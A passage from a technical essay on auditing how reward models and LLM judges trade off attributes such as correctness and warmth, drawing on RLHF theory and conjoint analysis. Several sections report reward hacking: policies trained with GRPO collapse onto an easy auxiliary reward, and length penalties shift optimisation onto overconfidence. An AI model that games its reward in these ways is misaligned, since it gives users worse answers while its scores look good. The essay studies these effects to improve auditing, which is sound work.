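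| $a = 8$, mild tradeoff | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| $a = 3$ | 6% | 24% | 11% |
| $a = 2$, quarter circle | 11% | 40% | 5% |
| $a = 1.1$, nearly straight | 29% | 67% | 0% |

When the tradeoff is mild, some answer is nearly the best on both attributes, and optimising against almost any judge that gives weight to both will lead to it. When the frontier is nearly straight, ranking the attributes in the right order matters most. Between these cases, the judge's weights can be further off than one might expect. McClelland finds that on the quarter circle, if the true weight on warmth is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 gives at least 95% of the attainable value. The doctors would therefore lose less than 5% with any judge whose slope is between 1.5 and 9.

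Real choices have a limited number of options, so a wrong tradeoff may leave the chosen option unchanged or may change it abruptly. The Automobile Club of Southern California had weights for 11 attributes of cars. Among 24 cars, equal weights picked one that scored 59 under the Club's weights, 13% below the best car's 68. Weights based only on the attributes' order of importance picked the same car as the Club's weights. In the Denver ammunition case, equal weights would have given a city whose true weight on stopping power was 0.7 only 65% of the attainable value.

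### Stopping short of the frontier

Developers rarely push a model all the way to the frontier. RLHF charges a price $\lambda$ for drifting from the starting policy, and best-of-N selection only chooses among answers that the policy already writes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start from the known solution to the RLHF objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

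The formula shows what a wrong slope does after limited training. If the attributes of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of those attributes with weights $b$, then the attributes of the optimal policy's answers are also normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, but their mean is shifted by $\Sigma b/\lambda$.

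If the doctors' weights are $d$, the shift raises their average score by $d^\top \Sigma b/\lambda$, and the KL drift is $b^\top \Sigma b/(2\lambda^2)$. For a fixed amount of drift, the gain is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{d^\top \Sigma b}{\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma b}} = \rho \sqrt{d^\top \Sigma d}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. Training directly on the doctors' score would give $\rho = 1$. So the judge delivers exactly a fraction $\rho$ of the gain that the doctors could have had, and the same fraction applies to best-of-N selection when the scores are normal. With the correlations from McClelland's theorem, the judge delivers 96% of the possible gain when correctness and warmth correlate at 0.5, 89% when they are uncorrelated, and 36% when they correlate at −0.93. The correlation that matters here is the one among the policy's own answers, which may differ from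 the one in the test set.

### Rewards that leave an attribute out

A reward that ignores an attribute gives it a weight of zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a person who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward counts only some of them. Limited resources force tradeoffs among the attributes, and the agent keeps moving resources from those its reward leaves out to those it counts. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this eventually drives the person's utility down without limit.

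Suppose, for example, that the frontier between warmth $w$ and correctness $c$ is $w = 2 - c^2$, so each further gain in correctness reduces warmth by more than the last. The doctors' score along this frontier is $2 + 3c - c^2$. If the reward counts only correctness, the optimiser keeps raising $c$. The doctors' score rises from 2 at $c = 0$ to 4.25 at $c = 1.5$, falls back to 2 at $c = 3$ and then keeps falling.

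On the quarter circle, ignoring warmth led to a loss of only 5%, because warmth couldn't fall below zero. The severe result requires an attribute that can get much worse and an optimiser that doesn't stop early. Their theorem is about an idealised agent, so it doesn't show how far a real language model would go. They also show that the person can do better by revising the reward as the agent proceeds.

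### Does agreement predict training results?

RewardBench 2 found that overall agreement predicts how well a reward model works fairly well for best-of-N selection but poorly for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement-learning runs, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as they shared a lineage with the policy being trained. Malik and colleagues didn't vary any tradeoff, so the difference between the two uses isn't evidence about slopes.

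A reward model with the right tradeoffs can still be slow to improve a language model, as an experiment by Razin and colleagues shows. They treated one strong reward model as the true reward and trained five others to imitate it. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, and its tradeoffs were also right, because an increasing transformation leaves slopes unchanged. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own answers.

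That ranking holds for short training runs. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall. In best-of-N selection, the spread of the scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why some reward errors help training. Reinforcement learning raises an answer's probability in proportion to both its current probability and how far its reward exceeds the average. A common, mediocre answer can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one, and training can stall on the mediocre answer. A reward that wrongly marks that answer as bad avoids the delay.

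Shang and colleagues built a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when all the rejected answers score below the policy's current average, since those answers rarely gain probability. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This is more evidence that accuracy is insufficient, but the reasons have little to do with how a judge weighs one quality against another.

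The closest evidence on weights comes from reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), someone's presentation has gone badly, and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply over the clinical one, but its written reasoning gives the bullet points as the reason. Verdicts on pairs like this can't show whether a judge rewards formatting or empathy.

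Lai and colleagues compared two such reward models with nearly equal accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 74.1% and 74.7%. The first model's reasons didn't match a reference explanation in 40% of its correct verdicts, compared with 59% for the second. A policy trained with the first model kept improving, while one trained with the second got much worse. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with training results at 0.366. The correlation rose to 0.947 when they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons also matched, and they found the same pattern on two other benchmarks.

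The sample was small, and most of the reward models were variants of the same two base models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and graded the matches. A written reason may also differ from what produced the verdict. The study supports checking why a judge decides as it does, but even an accurate reason only identifies the attribute that mattered, not how much of it would make up for a loss of another.

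### Correcting one weight at a time

If a reward model overvalues length, the obvious remedy is to penalise length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and ran each setting with four random seeds.

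| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on the quiz. Neither multiple-choice accuracy nor the model's tendency to give in to users changed by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty left confidence and quiz accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

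Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that suppressing one bias moves the optimisation pressure onto a related attribute. They suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the lack of hedging as confidence. The shift formula $\Sigma b/\lambda$ gives a simple version of the mechanism, because changing the weight on one attribute shifts every attribute correlated with it. If shorter answers tend to sound more confident, a penalty of $k$ per unit of length raises confidence by $k/\lambda$ times the size of the covariance between length and confidence, even if the weight on confidence stays the same.

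An audit can easily miss a wrong tradeoff that appears only once training changes the model's answers. A common correction for length fits the weight of length on an audit dataset, then subtracts that weight times length from the reward. Refitting on the same dataset then gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the correction always passes an audit on that data. But training moves the policy to answers that the dataset may not represent, and the fitted weights can be different for those answers.

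Lamparth and colleagues prove that this problem cannot be solved using the audit dataset alone. They construct a case with one reward, one correction and one dataset, but four different starting policies. Depending on the policy, the correction succeeds, succeeds but shifts another bias, replaces one bias with another, or overcorrects. Every statistic computed on the dataset, including slopes and accuracy, is the same in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer. This is the reason to audit the optimised model's own outputs as well.

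They then re-examined a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter ones, and three of these favoured short answers more strongly than they had previously favoured long ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. The correction improved best-of-N results in some cases and worsened them in others. With one reward model, mathematical accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

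Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Their training experiment used only one policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how common it is. It also doesn't establish how much weight the score should have given length.

### Weights that don't carry over to the policy

So far, the analysis has assumed that training finds the policy with the highest score. If it does, raising an attribute's weight can't reduce the amount of that attribute. Suppose a reward first weights three qualities equally and then gives the first one three times the weight of each of the others. Let $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the changes in the three qualities from the first optimum to the second. Since each point is the best under its own weights,

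$$\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3 \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad 3\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3 \ge 0$$

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives $2\Delta_1 \ge 0$.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) tested these weights on language models that turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. The reward combined syntax (whether a diagram follows the notation's rules), readability, and faithfulness to the description. Some runs weighted the three equally, and others gave one 60% and the other two 20% each. Equal weights consistently did better. Emphasising a quality did not improve it, and in some runs the model collapsed into producing poor diagrams. By the inequalities above, a loss in the emphasised quality would mean that training had missed the optimum.

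Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show a more dramatic failure in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained two language models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another that was easier to get. In one setting the easier reward was for answers under 200 tokens, and in the other it was for any final answer below zero, though only about 5% of problems had a negative answer. The table gives the share of problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

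| Model and extra reward | Correctness only | Equal weights | 0.9 correctness, 0.1 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short answers | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answers | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.616 |

With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the other reward, the slope is 9 in favour of correctness, but correctness still collapsed in three of the four cases. Under equal weights, collapsing earns the smaller model a higher score, because it gets only about 0.31 of its answers right when trained on correctness alone but can earn the other reward nearly every time by always giving a negative number. Under the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, the published figures imply that the collapsed policy earns an average reward of about 0.12, while the policy trained on correctness alone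 would earn about 0.28. Training therefore ended at a much lower score than the model could reach, even though the slope was reasonable.

This happens partly because GRPO standardises rewards within each group of answers. Suppose a hard problem gets eight wrong answers, two of them short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each short answer an advantage of 1.73. A weight of 0.5 gives the same advantage, because the weight cancels. On problems the model can't yet solve, training therefore reinforces only brevity, however small its weight. Li and colleagues found that lower weights delayed the collapse but didn't reliably prevent it.

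Shang and colleagues found a related problem with partial credit. They trained a model to follow two instructions at once and gave half a point for each one it followed. An instruction might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, the model sometimes learned only that one, even though both earned the same reward. Giving one point for following both, and nothing otherwise, could teach the model both.

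A reward's slope shows where a successful optimiser would stop, but a particular training run may end elsewhere. Best-of-N selection avoids this complication because it involves no training.

### Scores whose slope depends on the level

With a weighted sum, a unit of warmth is worth the same in a cold answer as in one that is already very warm. Developers can change this by applying a concave function, one that flattens as it rises, to each attribute before adding them. With logarithms, the score is $\alpha \log c + (1-\alpha)\log w$, and its slope is

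$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{w}{c}$$

The less correct an answer already is, the more warmth it takes to make up for a further loss of correctness. Wang and colleagues get the same effect by transforming two separate rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If a response beats a benchmark answer with probability $p_1$ on one property and $p_2$ on the other, offsetting a small loss in the first reward takes a gain $(1-p_1)/(1-p_2)$ times as large in the second.

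Concave scores make an optimiser less sensitive to small errors in the weights. On the straight frontier $c + w = 1$, the logarithmic score is highest at $c = \alpha$. With a judge that has $\alpha = 0.49$, the optimiser therefore stops at (0.49, 0.51) instead of going to (0, 1), and the doctors lose 34% instead of 67%. But if the doctors do score answers as $3c + w$, the logarithmic score causes a loss even with the right weight. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the optimiser stops at (0.75, 0.25) and the doctors lose 17%, whereas they would lose nothing under the plain sum with the right weights. A developer needs to know whether the reference's slope varies with the level before deciding how concave to make the score.

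Li and colleagues propose a reward that gives no credit for brevity unless the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. With this reward, the two models solved 45.3% and 58.1% of the problems, close to the results of training on correctness alone, with answers 33% and 44% shorter. Another rule in the same experiments rewarded only answers that were both correct and short. Correct answers of more than 200 tokens therefore earned nothing, and the models solved only 14.2% and 21.9% of the problems.

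## How does conjoint analysis recover tradeoffs from choices?

In the invented examples, the weights of the doctors and the judge were given. In practice, an auditor may see only which of two answers each of them prefers. Conjoint analysis estimates tradeoff slopes from such choices. The researcher deliberately varies the attributes of the options, records which option each respondent picks, and estimates how much weight each attribute had in those choices.

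### From rankings to random utility

Conjoint analysis takes its name from conjoint measurement, a theory that the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. The theory starts from a person's ranking of every combination of levels of two or more attributes. If the ranking meets certain conditions, the person ranks the combinations as if they had given each level a number and compared the sums. One condition, independence, requires that someone who ranks a warm correct answer above a cold correct one also rank a warm incorrect answer above a cold incorrect one.

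Marketing researchers took up the idea in the early 1970s to find out what customers valued in a product. They soon replaced full rankings with ratings of a few combinations, and replaced the formal conditions with regression. Louviere, Flynn and Carson point out in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* (2010) that the original theory doesn't account for error, although people's rankings generally violate at least one of its conditions.

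A different theory starts with error. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's utility for an option has a systematic part $V$, which depends on the option's attributes, and a random part $\varepsilon$, which covers everything the researcher can't see:

$$U = V + \varepsilon$$

The person picks the option with the higher $U$, but $U$ has a random part, so the researcher can predict only the probability of each choice. Thurstone assumed that the random parts follow a normal distribution, which makes the probabilities hard to compute with more than two options. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden used the Gumbel distribution instead, which looks similar but gives a simple formula. Economists call the result the logit model. With two options, its formula is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models, with $V$ in place of the reward model's score.

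Experiments built on this theory are called discrete choice experiments. Louviere and colleagues object to treating them as a kind of conjoint analysis, and add that many studies using that older name are really discrete choice experiments. Political scientists and marketing firms mostly ignore the distinction and call the method choice-based conjoint analysis.

### Building the pairs

Suppose an auditor writes four versions of an answer to each of 60 medical questions, combining lower or higher correctness with lower or higher warmth. The two levels of each attribute are one standard deviation apart. This assumes that the auditor can change one attribute without changing the others, which is difficult. Because each level of correctness appears with each level of warmth, the auditor can tell a preference for correct answers from a preference for warm ones. The two could be confused if the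 more correct answers also tended to be warmer.

Most conjoint experiments have too many possible combinations of attributes to show them all. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,407 Americans each saw five pairs of imaginary immigrants and chose which to admit. The immigrants varied on nine attributes, including education, profession and country of origin. These attributes could be combined in over 1.4 million ways, but the respondents made only about 7,000 choices.

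The older solution was to pick a small set of combinations in which the attributes vary independently. Louviere and colleagues warn that such sets usually make interactions impossible to detect. For example, an auditor might code correctness, warmth and length as −1 or +1 and keep only the four combinations in which length equals correctness times warmth. Any two of these attributes are uncorrelated, but if the judge gives extra credit to answers that are both correct and warm, that credit will appear in the analysis as a preference for length.

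*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) recommends drawing the attributes of every option at random. Researchers can still rule out absurd combinations, such as a doctor with less than two years of college in the paper's immigration experiment. The method assumes that a choice doesn't depend on which option comes first or on the pairs the respondent saw earlier. An LLM judge that sees each pair in a new context can't be influenced by earlier pairs, but it may well favour the first answer, so the auditor should randomise the order.

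### From choices to a slope

The auditor shows three kinds of pair for each question, leaving out the pair in which one answer is better on both attributes. The panel of doctors and two LLM judges each choose once per pair. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many times out of 60 each picked the first answer described.

| Pair | Doctors | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More correct against less correct, equally warm | 45 | 40 | 48 |
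| Warmer against colder, equally correct | 36 | 40 | 48 |
| More correct but colder against less correct but warmer | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The auditor then fits a logit with $V = b_c c + b_w w$, choosing the weights $b_c$ and $b_w$ that make the observed choices most probable. This usually takes a computer, but here the weights can be worked out by hand. In the logit model, the log odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference in their $V$. The doctors chose the more correct answer 45 times and the less correct one 15 times, so $b_c = \ln 3 = 1.10$. They chose the warmer answer 36 times to 24, so $b_w = \ln 1.5 = 0.41$. The model then predicts odds of $3/1.5 = 2$ for the third kind of pair, which matches the 40 choices to 20, though real data would never fit exactly.

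Dividing one weight by the other gives the slope of correctness in terms of warmth.

| | Weight on correctness | Weight on warmth | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.10 | 0.41 | 2.71 |
| Judge A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Judge B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1 |

From the raw weights alone, correctness seems to matter more to Judge B's choices than to the doctors'. But warmth also matters more, by a wider margin, so Judge B's slope is lower.

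### Why the noise cancels

The two judges differ only in how consistently they choose. To see this, let the random part of the utility have a size $\sigma$, so that $U = \beta_c c + \beta_w w + \sigma\varepsilon$. Dividing everything by $\sigma$ doesn't change which option has the higher utility, so the choices can't reveal $\sigma$ separately. The logit recovers only

$$b_c = \frac{\beta_c}{\sigma}, \qquad b_w = \frac{\beta_w}{\sigma}$$

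A respondent with half the noise gets weights twice as large, and this is the whole difference between Judge A and Judge B. When the auditor takes the ratio, $\sigma$ drops out:

$$\frac{b_c}{b_w} = \frac{\beta_c/\sigma}{\beta_w/\sigma} = \frac{\beta_c}{\beta_w}$$

Auditors can therefore compare judges that differ in consistency by their slopes but not by their raw weights. Louviere and colleagues caution that the noise cancels only in simple ratios like this one. Willingness to pay for a whole product, rather than for a small improvement in it, generally still depends on the noise.

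Economists have long used the same reasoning to compare two sources of choices. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa (1990) asked whether people who answer surveys about travel between Dutch cities make the same tradeoffs as people who actually travel. If they do, the two sets of weights should be proportional, with a constant that reflects the difference in noise. The data were consistent with this. According to Louviere and colleagues, researchers have since repeated the test dozens of times, and proportionality often holds approximately. An auditor who compares a judge with a panel asks the same question. Louviere and colleagues also reject the usual alternative, the percentage of choices that a model predicts correctly, as "a criterion with no known statistical properties".

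If a judge picked the more correct answer in all 60 pairs, the odds would be 60 to 0 and the logit's fitted weight would be infinite. The auditor could then add pairs that offer different amounts of warmth per unit of correctness and look for the ratio at which the judge switches. With a reward model, it is better to skip the choices, because the model gives every answer a score. The auditor can regress those scores on the attributes and divide the coefficients.

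When an LLM judge reports a probability for each verdict, the auditor can change two attributes slightly, one at a time, and divide one resulting change in probability by the other. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) proves that, in a logit, this gives the ratio of the coefficients. Turning a score into a probability is another change of scale, so it doesn't change the slope.

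### How uncertain is a ratio?

The doctors' slope of 2.71 rests on 180 choices. Treating the choices as independent, the standard errors of the two weights are 0.23 and 0.22, and their covariance is 0.026. The delta method, the usual way to turn these into an error for the slope, approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate. Writing $s$ for the estimated slope, it gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b_c) - 2s\,\mathrm{Cov}(b_c, b_w) + s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b_w)}{b_w^2}$$

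The standard error is 1.28, and the 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 5.22. The interval includes 1, so the doctors might have the same slope as the judges.

That conclusion is wrong, because the straight-line approximation fails here. The doctors' weight on warmth is 0.41, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.84. The slope is 1.10 divided by this weight, so it is 1.3 when the weight is 0.84, 11 when the weight is 0.1, and enormous when the weight is just above zero. If the weight is just below zero, meaning the doctors slightly dislike warmth, the slope is enormous and negative. A symmetric interval around 2.71 can't describe this range of slopes.

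The statistician Edgar Fieller's method avoids the division. For any candidate slope $s$, it looks at $b_c - s\,b_w$, which should be zero on average if $s$ is the true slope. The interval keeps every $s$ for which

$$\left(b_c - s\,b_w\right)^2 \le 1.96^2\left[\mathrm{Var}(b_c) - 2s\,\mathrm{Cov}(b_c,b_w) + s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b_w)\right]$$

For the doctors, Fieller's interval includes every slope above 1.38 and every slope below −31. It includes both ranges because very large positive and very large negative slopes both mean that warmth hardly counts. These data therefore rule out a slope of 1, but they can't show how much the doctors' slope exceeds 1.38. The interval is unbounded like this whenever the weight in the denominator isn't significantly different from zero.

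More data would help. With the same proportions and 240 pairs of each kind, Fieller's interval is 1.86 to 5.29 and the delta method's is 1.45 to 3.96. It also helps to put the better-measured attribute in the denominator. The doctors' slope of warmth in terms of correctness is 0.37, and the two methods nearly agree on its interval even with 60 pairs of each kind. Fieller's method gives −0.03 to 0.72, and the delta method gives 0.03 to 0.71.

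The auditor can again avoid dividing when comparing the doctors with Judge A. If their slopes are equal, the doctors' $b_c$ times the judge's $b_w$ equals the doctors' $b_w$ times the judge's $b_c$. The slopes differ nearly threefold, but with 60 pairs of each kind, the difference between these products is 1.83 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With 240 pairs of each kind, it would be 3.67 standard errors from zero, so it takes several hundred choices to establish even a difference this large.

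The real number may be higher still, because choices by the same person aren't independent. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) reanalysed experiments on how Americans choose between political candidates. Allowing for this dependence made the standard errors 1.8 times as large in an experiment where each person made three choices, and 3.7 times as large in one where each made about 13. An auditor should similarly group the choices that share a doctor or a medical question.

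### Slopes that vary from answer to answer

A weighted sum has the same slope everywhere. To let the slope vary, the auditor can add an interaction, which is the product of two attributes, and a squared term for curvature:

$$V = b_c c + b_w w + b_{cw}\,cw + b_{cc}\,c^2$$

The slope is still the ratio of the two partial derivatives, but it now depends on the answer:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{b_c + b_{cw}w + 2b_{cc}c}{b_w + b_{cw}c}$$

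Suppose a judge has $b_c = 1.2$, $b_w = 0.4$, $b_{cw} = 0.2$ and no curvature, so warmth counts for more as correctness rises. At average warmth, the slope is 3 for an answer of average correctness, 2 for an answer one unit more correct, and 6 for an answer one unit less correct. At two units below average correctness, warmth stops counting, so no finite slope exists. The slope's uncertainty also grows as its denominator approaches zero, so an auditor may be able to measure the slope well for good answers but hardly at all for bad ones.

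Estimating these terms takes more data and a suitable design. Two levels of correctness are enough to show an interaction, but showing curvature takes at least three. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) describes a test for differences between groups of respondents, in which the researcher fits the model with and without the interactions and interprets them only if they improve the fit. It also notes that survey experiments often have too little data for this. Louviere, Street and colleagues report that most researchers think surveys ask each person too few questions to fit a separate model for that person. A machine judge can make thousands of choices, so it is easier to collect enough data from one.

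No standard design is reliable for every kind of judge. Earlier simulations had suggested that common designs recover the right weights and that random designs are more efficient than main-effects designs. *A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Carson, Louviere and Wasi, 2009) showed that these results depended on the particular utility formulas in the simulations. An auditor can check a design by simulating judges with known interactions and seeing whether the analysis recovers those interactions.

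A neural network can be added to the formula to find the curvature. But if the network can also use correctness, it can take over part of the weight on correctness without changing any predictions, so the fitted weight is no longer meaningful. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions* shows that this happens when the formula and the network are trained together, and avoids it by estimating the weights first and then holding them fixed.

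### An effect averaged over everything else

The logit gives the right slopes only if its formula is right. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto wanted a measure that doesn't depend on how people make up their minds, and proposed the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the change in the probability that someone chooses an option when one attribute changes level, averaged over everything else:

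$$\text{AMCE} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(t_1, \text{rest}) - Y(t_0, \text{rest})\right]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the respondent chooses the option and 0 otherwise, $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the two levels, and "rest" covers the option's other attributes and all of its competitor's attributes. If the researcher draws every attribute independently at random, the AMCE is how often people chose options with level $t_1$ minus how often they chose options with level $t_0$. This simplicity has made the AMCE popular, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still lists it among the most common quantities such experiments estimate.

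The ratio of two AMCEs can come close to a slope. If the doctors' logit is right, and both answers in each pair are random draws from the four versions, the AMCE is 24.6 percentage points for correctness and 8.8 for warmth. Their ratio is 2.80, while the true slope is 2.71. They differ because the logit curve flattens as probabilities approach 0 and 1.

When two attributes interact, the ratio of their average effects can be far from the slope. The same averaging works for scores, where the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose a judge scores answers as $3c + 3w - 2cw$, with correctness $c$ and warmth $w$ both between 0 and 1, and an auditor tests only the four combinations of 0 and 1. A full unit of correctness adds 3 points to a cold answer and 1 to a warm one, so its average effect is 2. The average effect of warmth is also 2. The actual slope is $(3-2w)/(3-2c)$, which is 3 for a correct, cold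 answer and 1/3 for an incorrect, warm one, but the ratio of the average effects is 1, which suggests an even tradeoff.

The average also depends on the mix of answers in the experiment. In *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, Zhao and Ding (2021) express the effect of an attribute as a weighted average of its effects at each level of the other attribute. Correctness has an average effect of 2 points if half the answers are warm, but only 1.2 if 90% are warm, even though the judge is the same. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend weighting every combination equally unless there is a good reason not to, and always reporting the weights used.

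An attribute can matter even when its AMCE is near zero, since it may help some options and hurt others. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) notes that researchers often conclude that such an attribute is unimportant. The AMCE can still be used to check the logit. Acharya and colleagues compare the AMCE implied by their fitted model with the one taken directly from the choices. A large gap would suggest that the model's formula is wrong.

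### When most people prefer the opposite

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) argue in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that political scientists read the AMCE as showing what most people want, but that it can indicate the opposite even if every respondent is perfectly rational.

Suppose 60% of doctors choose the more correct answer, or the colder one when both are equally correct. The other 40% choose the warmer answer, or the more correct one when both are equally warm. As before, both answers in a pair are random draws from the four versions, and a doctor who sees two identical answers picks either with equal probability. Making an answer warm lowers its chance of being chosen by 25 points with the first group and raises it by 50 points with the second. The AMCE of warmth is therefore $0.6 \times (-25) + 0.4 \times 50 = +5$ points. It is positive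 even though most of the doctors prefer cold answers when correctness is equal, because the minority puts more weight on warmth.

Defenders of the AMCE accept this but deny that it is a flaw. Acharya and colleagues, who include one of the measure's inventors, point to work showing that it corresponds directly to vote shares. In the example, warm answers would win 52.5% of the choices and cold ones 47.5%. Someone who wants to know how often warm answers will win needs the first figure, and how strongly people feel should affect it. That figure doesn't measure how many doctors prefer warmth, but Abramson and colleagues offer a way to put upper and lower limits on that number.

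Acharya and colleagues try to estimate it directly, using a logit in which a neural network predicts each person's weights from characteristics such as age, income and party. In an experiment with 1,191 respondents, a candidate's gender had almost no effect on average, but they estimated that 83% of respondents preferred women. Gender accounted for only about 3% of the variation in a typical respondent's utility, so the preference was weak. The true share could be closer to half, because the average weight on gender wasn't significantly different from zero and people's weights may also vary in ways that these characteristics don't predict.

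The second example is about how voters weigh democratic principles against party and policy. An earlier analysis had found that only 11.7% of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote. In the new analysis, fewer than 5% of respondents favoured any of seven undemocratic actions, such as prosecuting journalists, but many cared more about party and policy. On average, sharing the respondent's party had a weight of 0.66, prosecuting journalists −0.80, and an action involving executive orders −0.46. Going by these averages, sharing a voter's party makes up for the action involving executive orders but not for prosecuting journalists.

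Averaging over people matters more for the panel of doctors than for a judge, which is a single respondent. Suppose half the doctors put a weight of 3 on correctness and 1 on warmth, and the other half put 1 on correctness and 2 on warmth. Dividing each group's correctness weight by its warmth weight gives slopes of 3 and 0.5, which average 1.75. But dividing the average correctness weight by the average warmth weight gives 1.33. Acharya and colleagues point out that the two figures generally differ, so an auditor has to say which one the judge should match, even though no doctor in this example has either slope.

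## What tradeoffs do language models show when they choose?

Several teams have run choice experiments on language models, much as they would on people. The models chose between hotel rooms, states of the world or tactful phrases rather than grading text. The experiments still matter for auditing judges because they show how a language model trades one good against another and how easily a prompt can change those tradeoffs.

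### Choosing a hotel room

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the fullest example in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They told each model that it was an assistant making every decision for a user, and had it choose between two hotel rooms. The rooms varied in seven attributes: view, floor, club access, free minibar contents, a smartphone for guests, whether the booking was refundable, and a nightly price from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200. These attributes combine in 480 ways, and the team paired the 480 rooms at random to make 240 dilemmas.

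The attributes come from a study by Masiero, Heo and Pan (2015), who estimated what guests would pay for each feature of a room at a medium-sized Hong Kong hotel. Willingness to pay is the slope of a tradeoff against money. To estimate it, Reusens and colleagues fitted a logit to each model's choices and divided the weight on each feature by the weight on price. The table gives the results in Hong Kong dollars per night.

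| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |

As expected, all three models were more likely to choose a room with better features and less likely to choose one with a higher price. But guests valued the view 1.8 times as much as the club, while the models valued it only 9% to 31% as much. These values imply that, at the same price, guests would choose a room with the view over one with the club, and all three models would choose the club.

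Comparing the raw weights would have been misleading. Gemini's weight on the club was 9.9 and Llama's was 1.9, but Gemini's weight on price was also much larger, at 13.3 against 1.2, so Llama has the higher willingness to pay for the club. Llama's figure of HK$1,874 is an extrapolation, because no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600.

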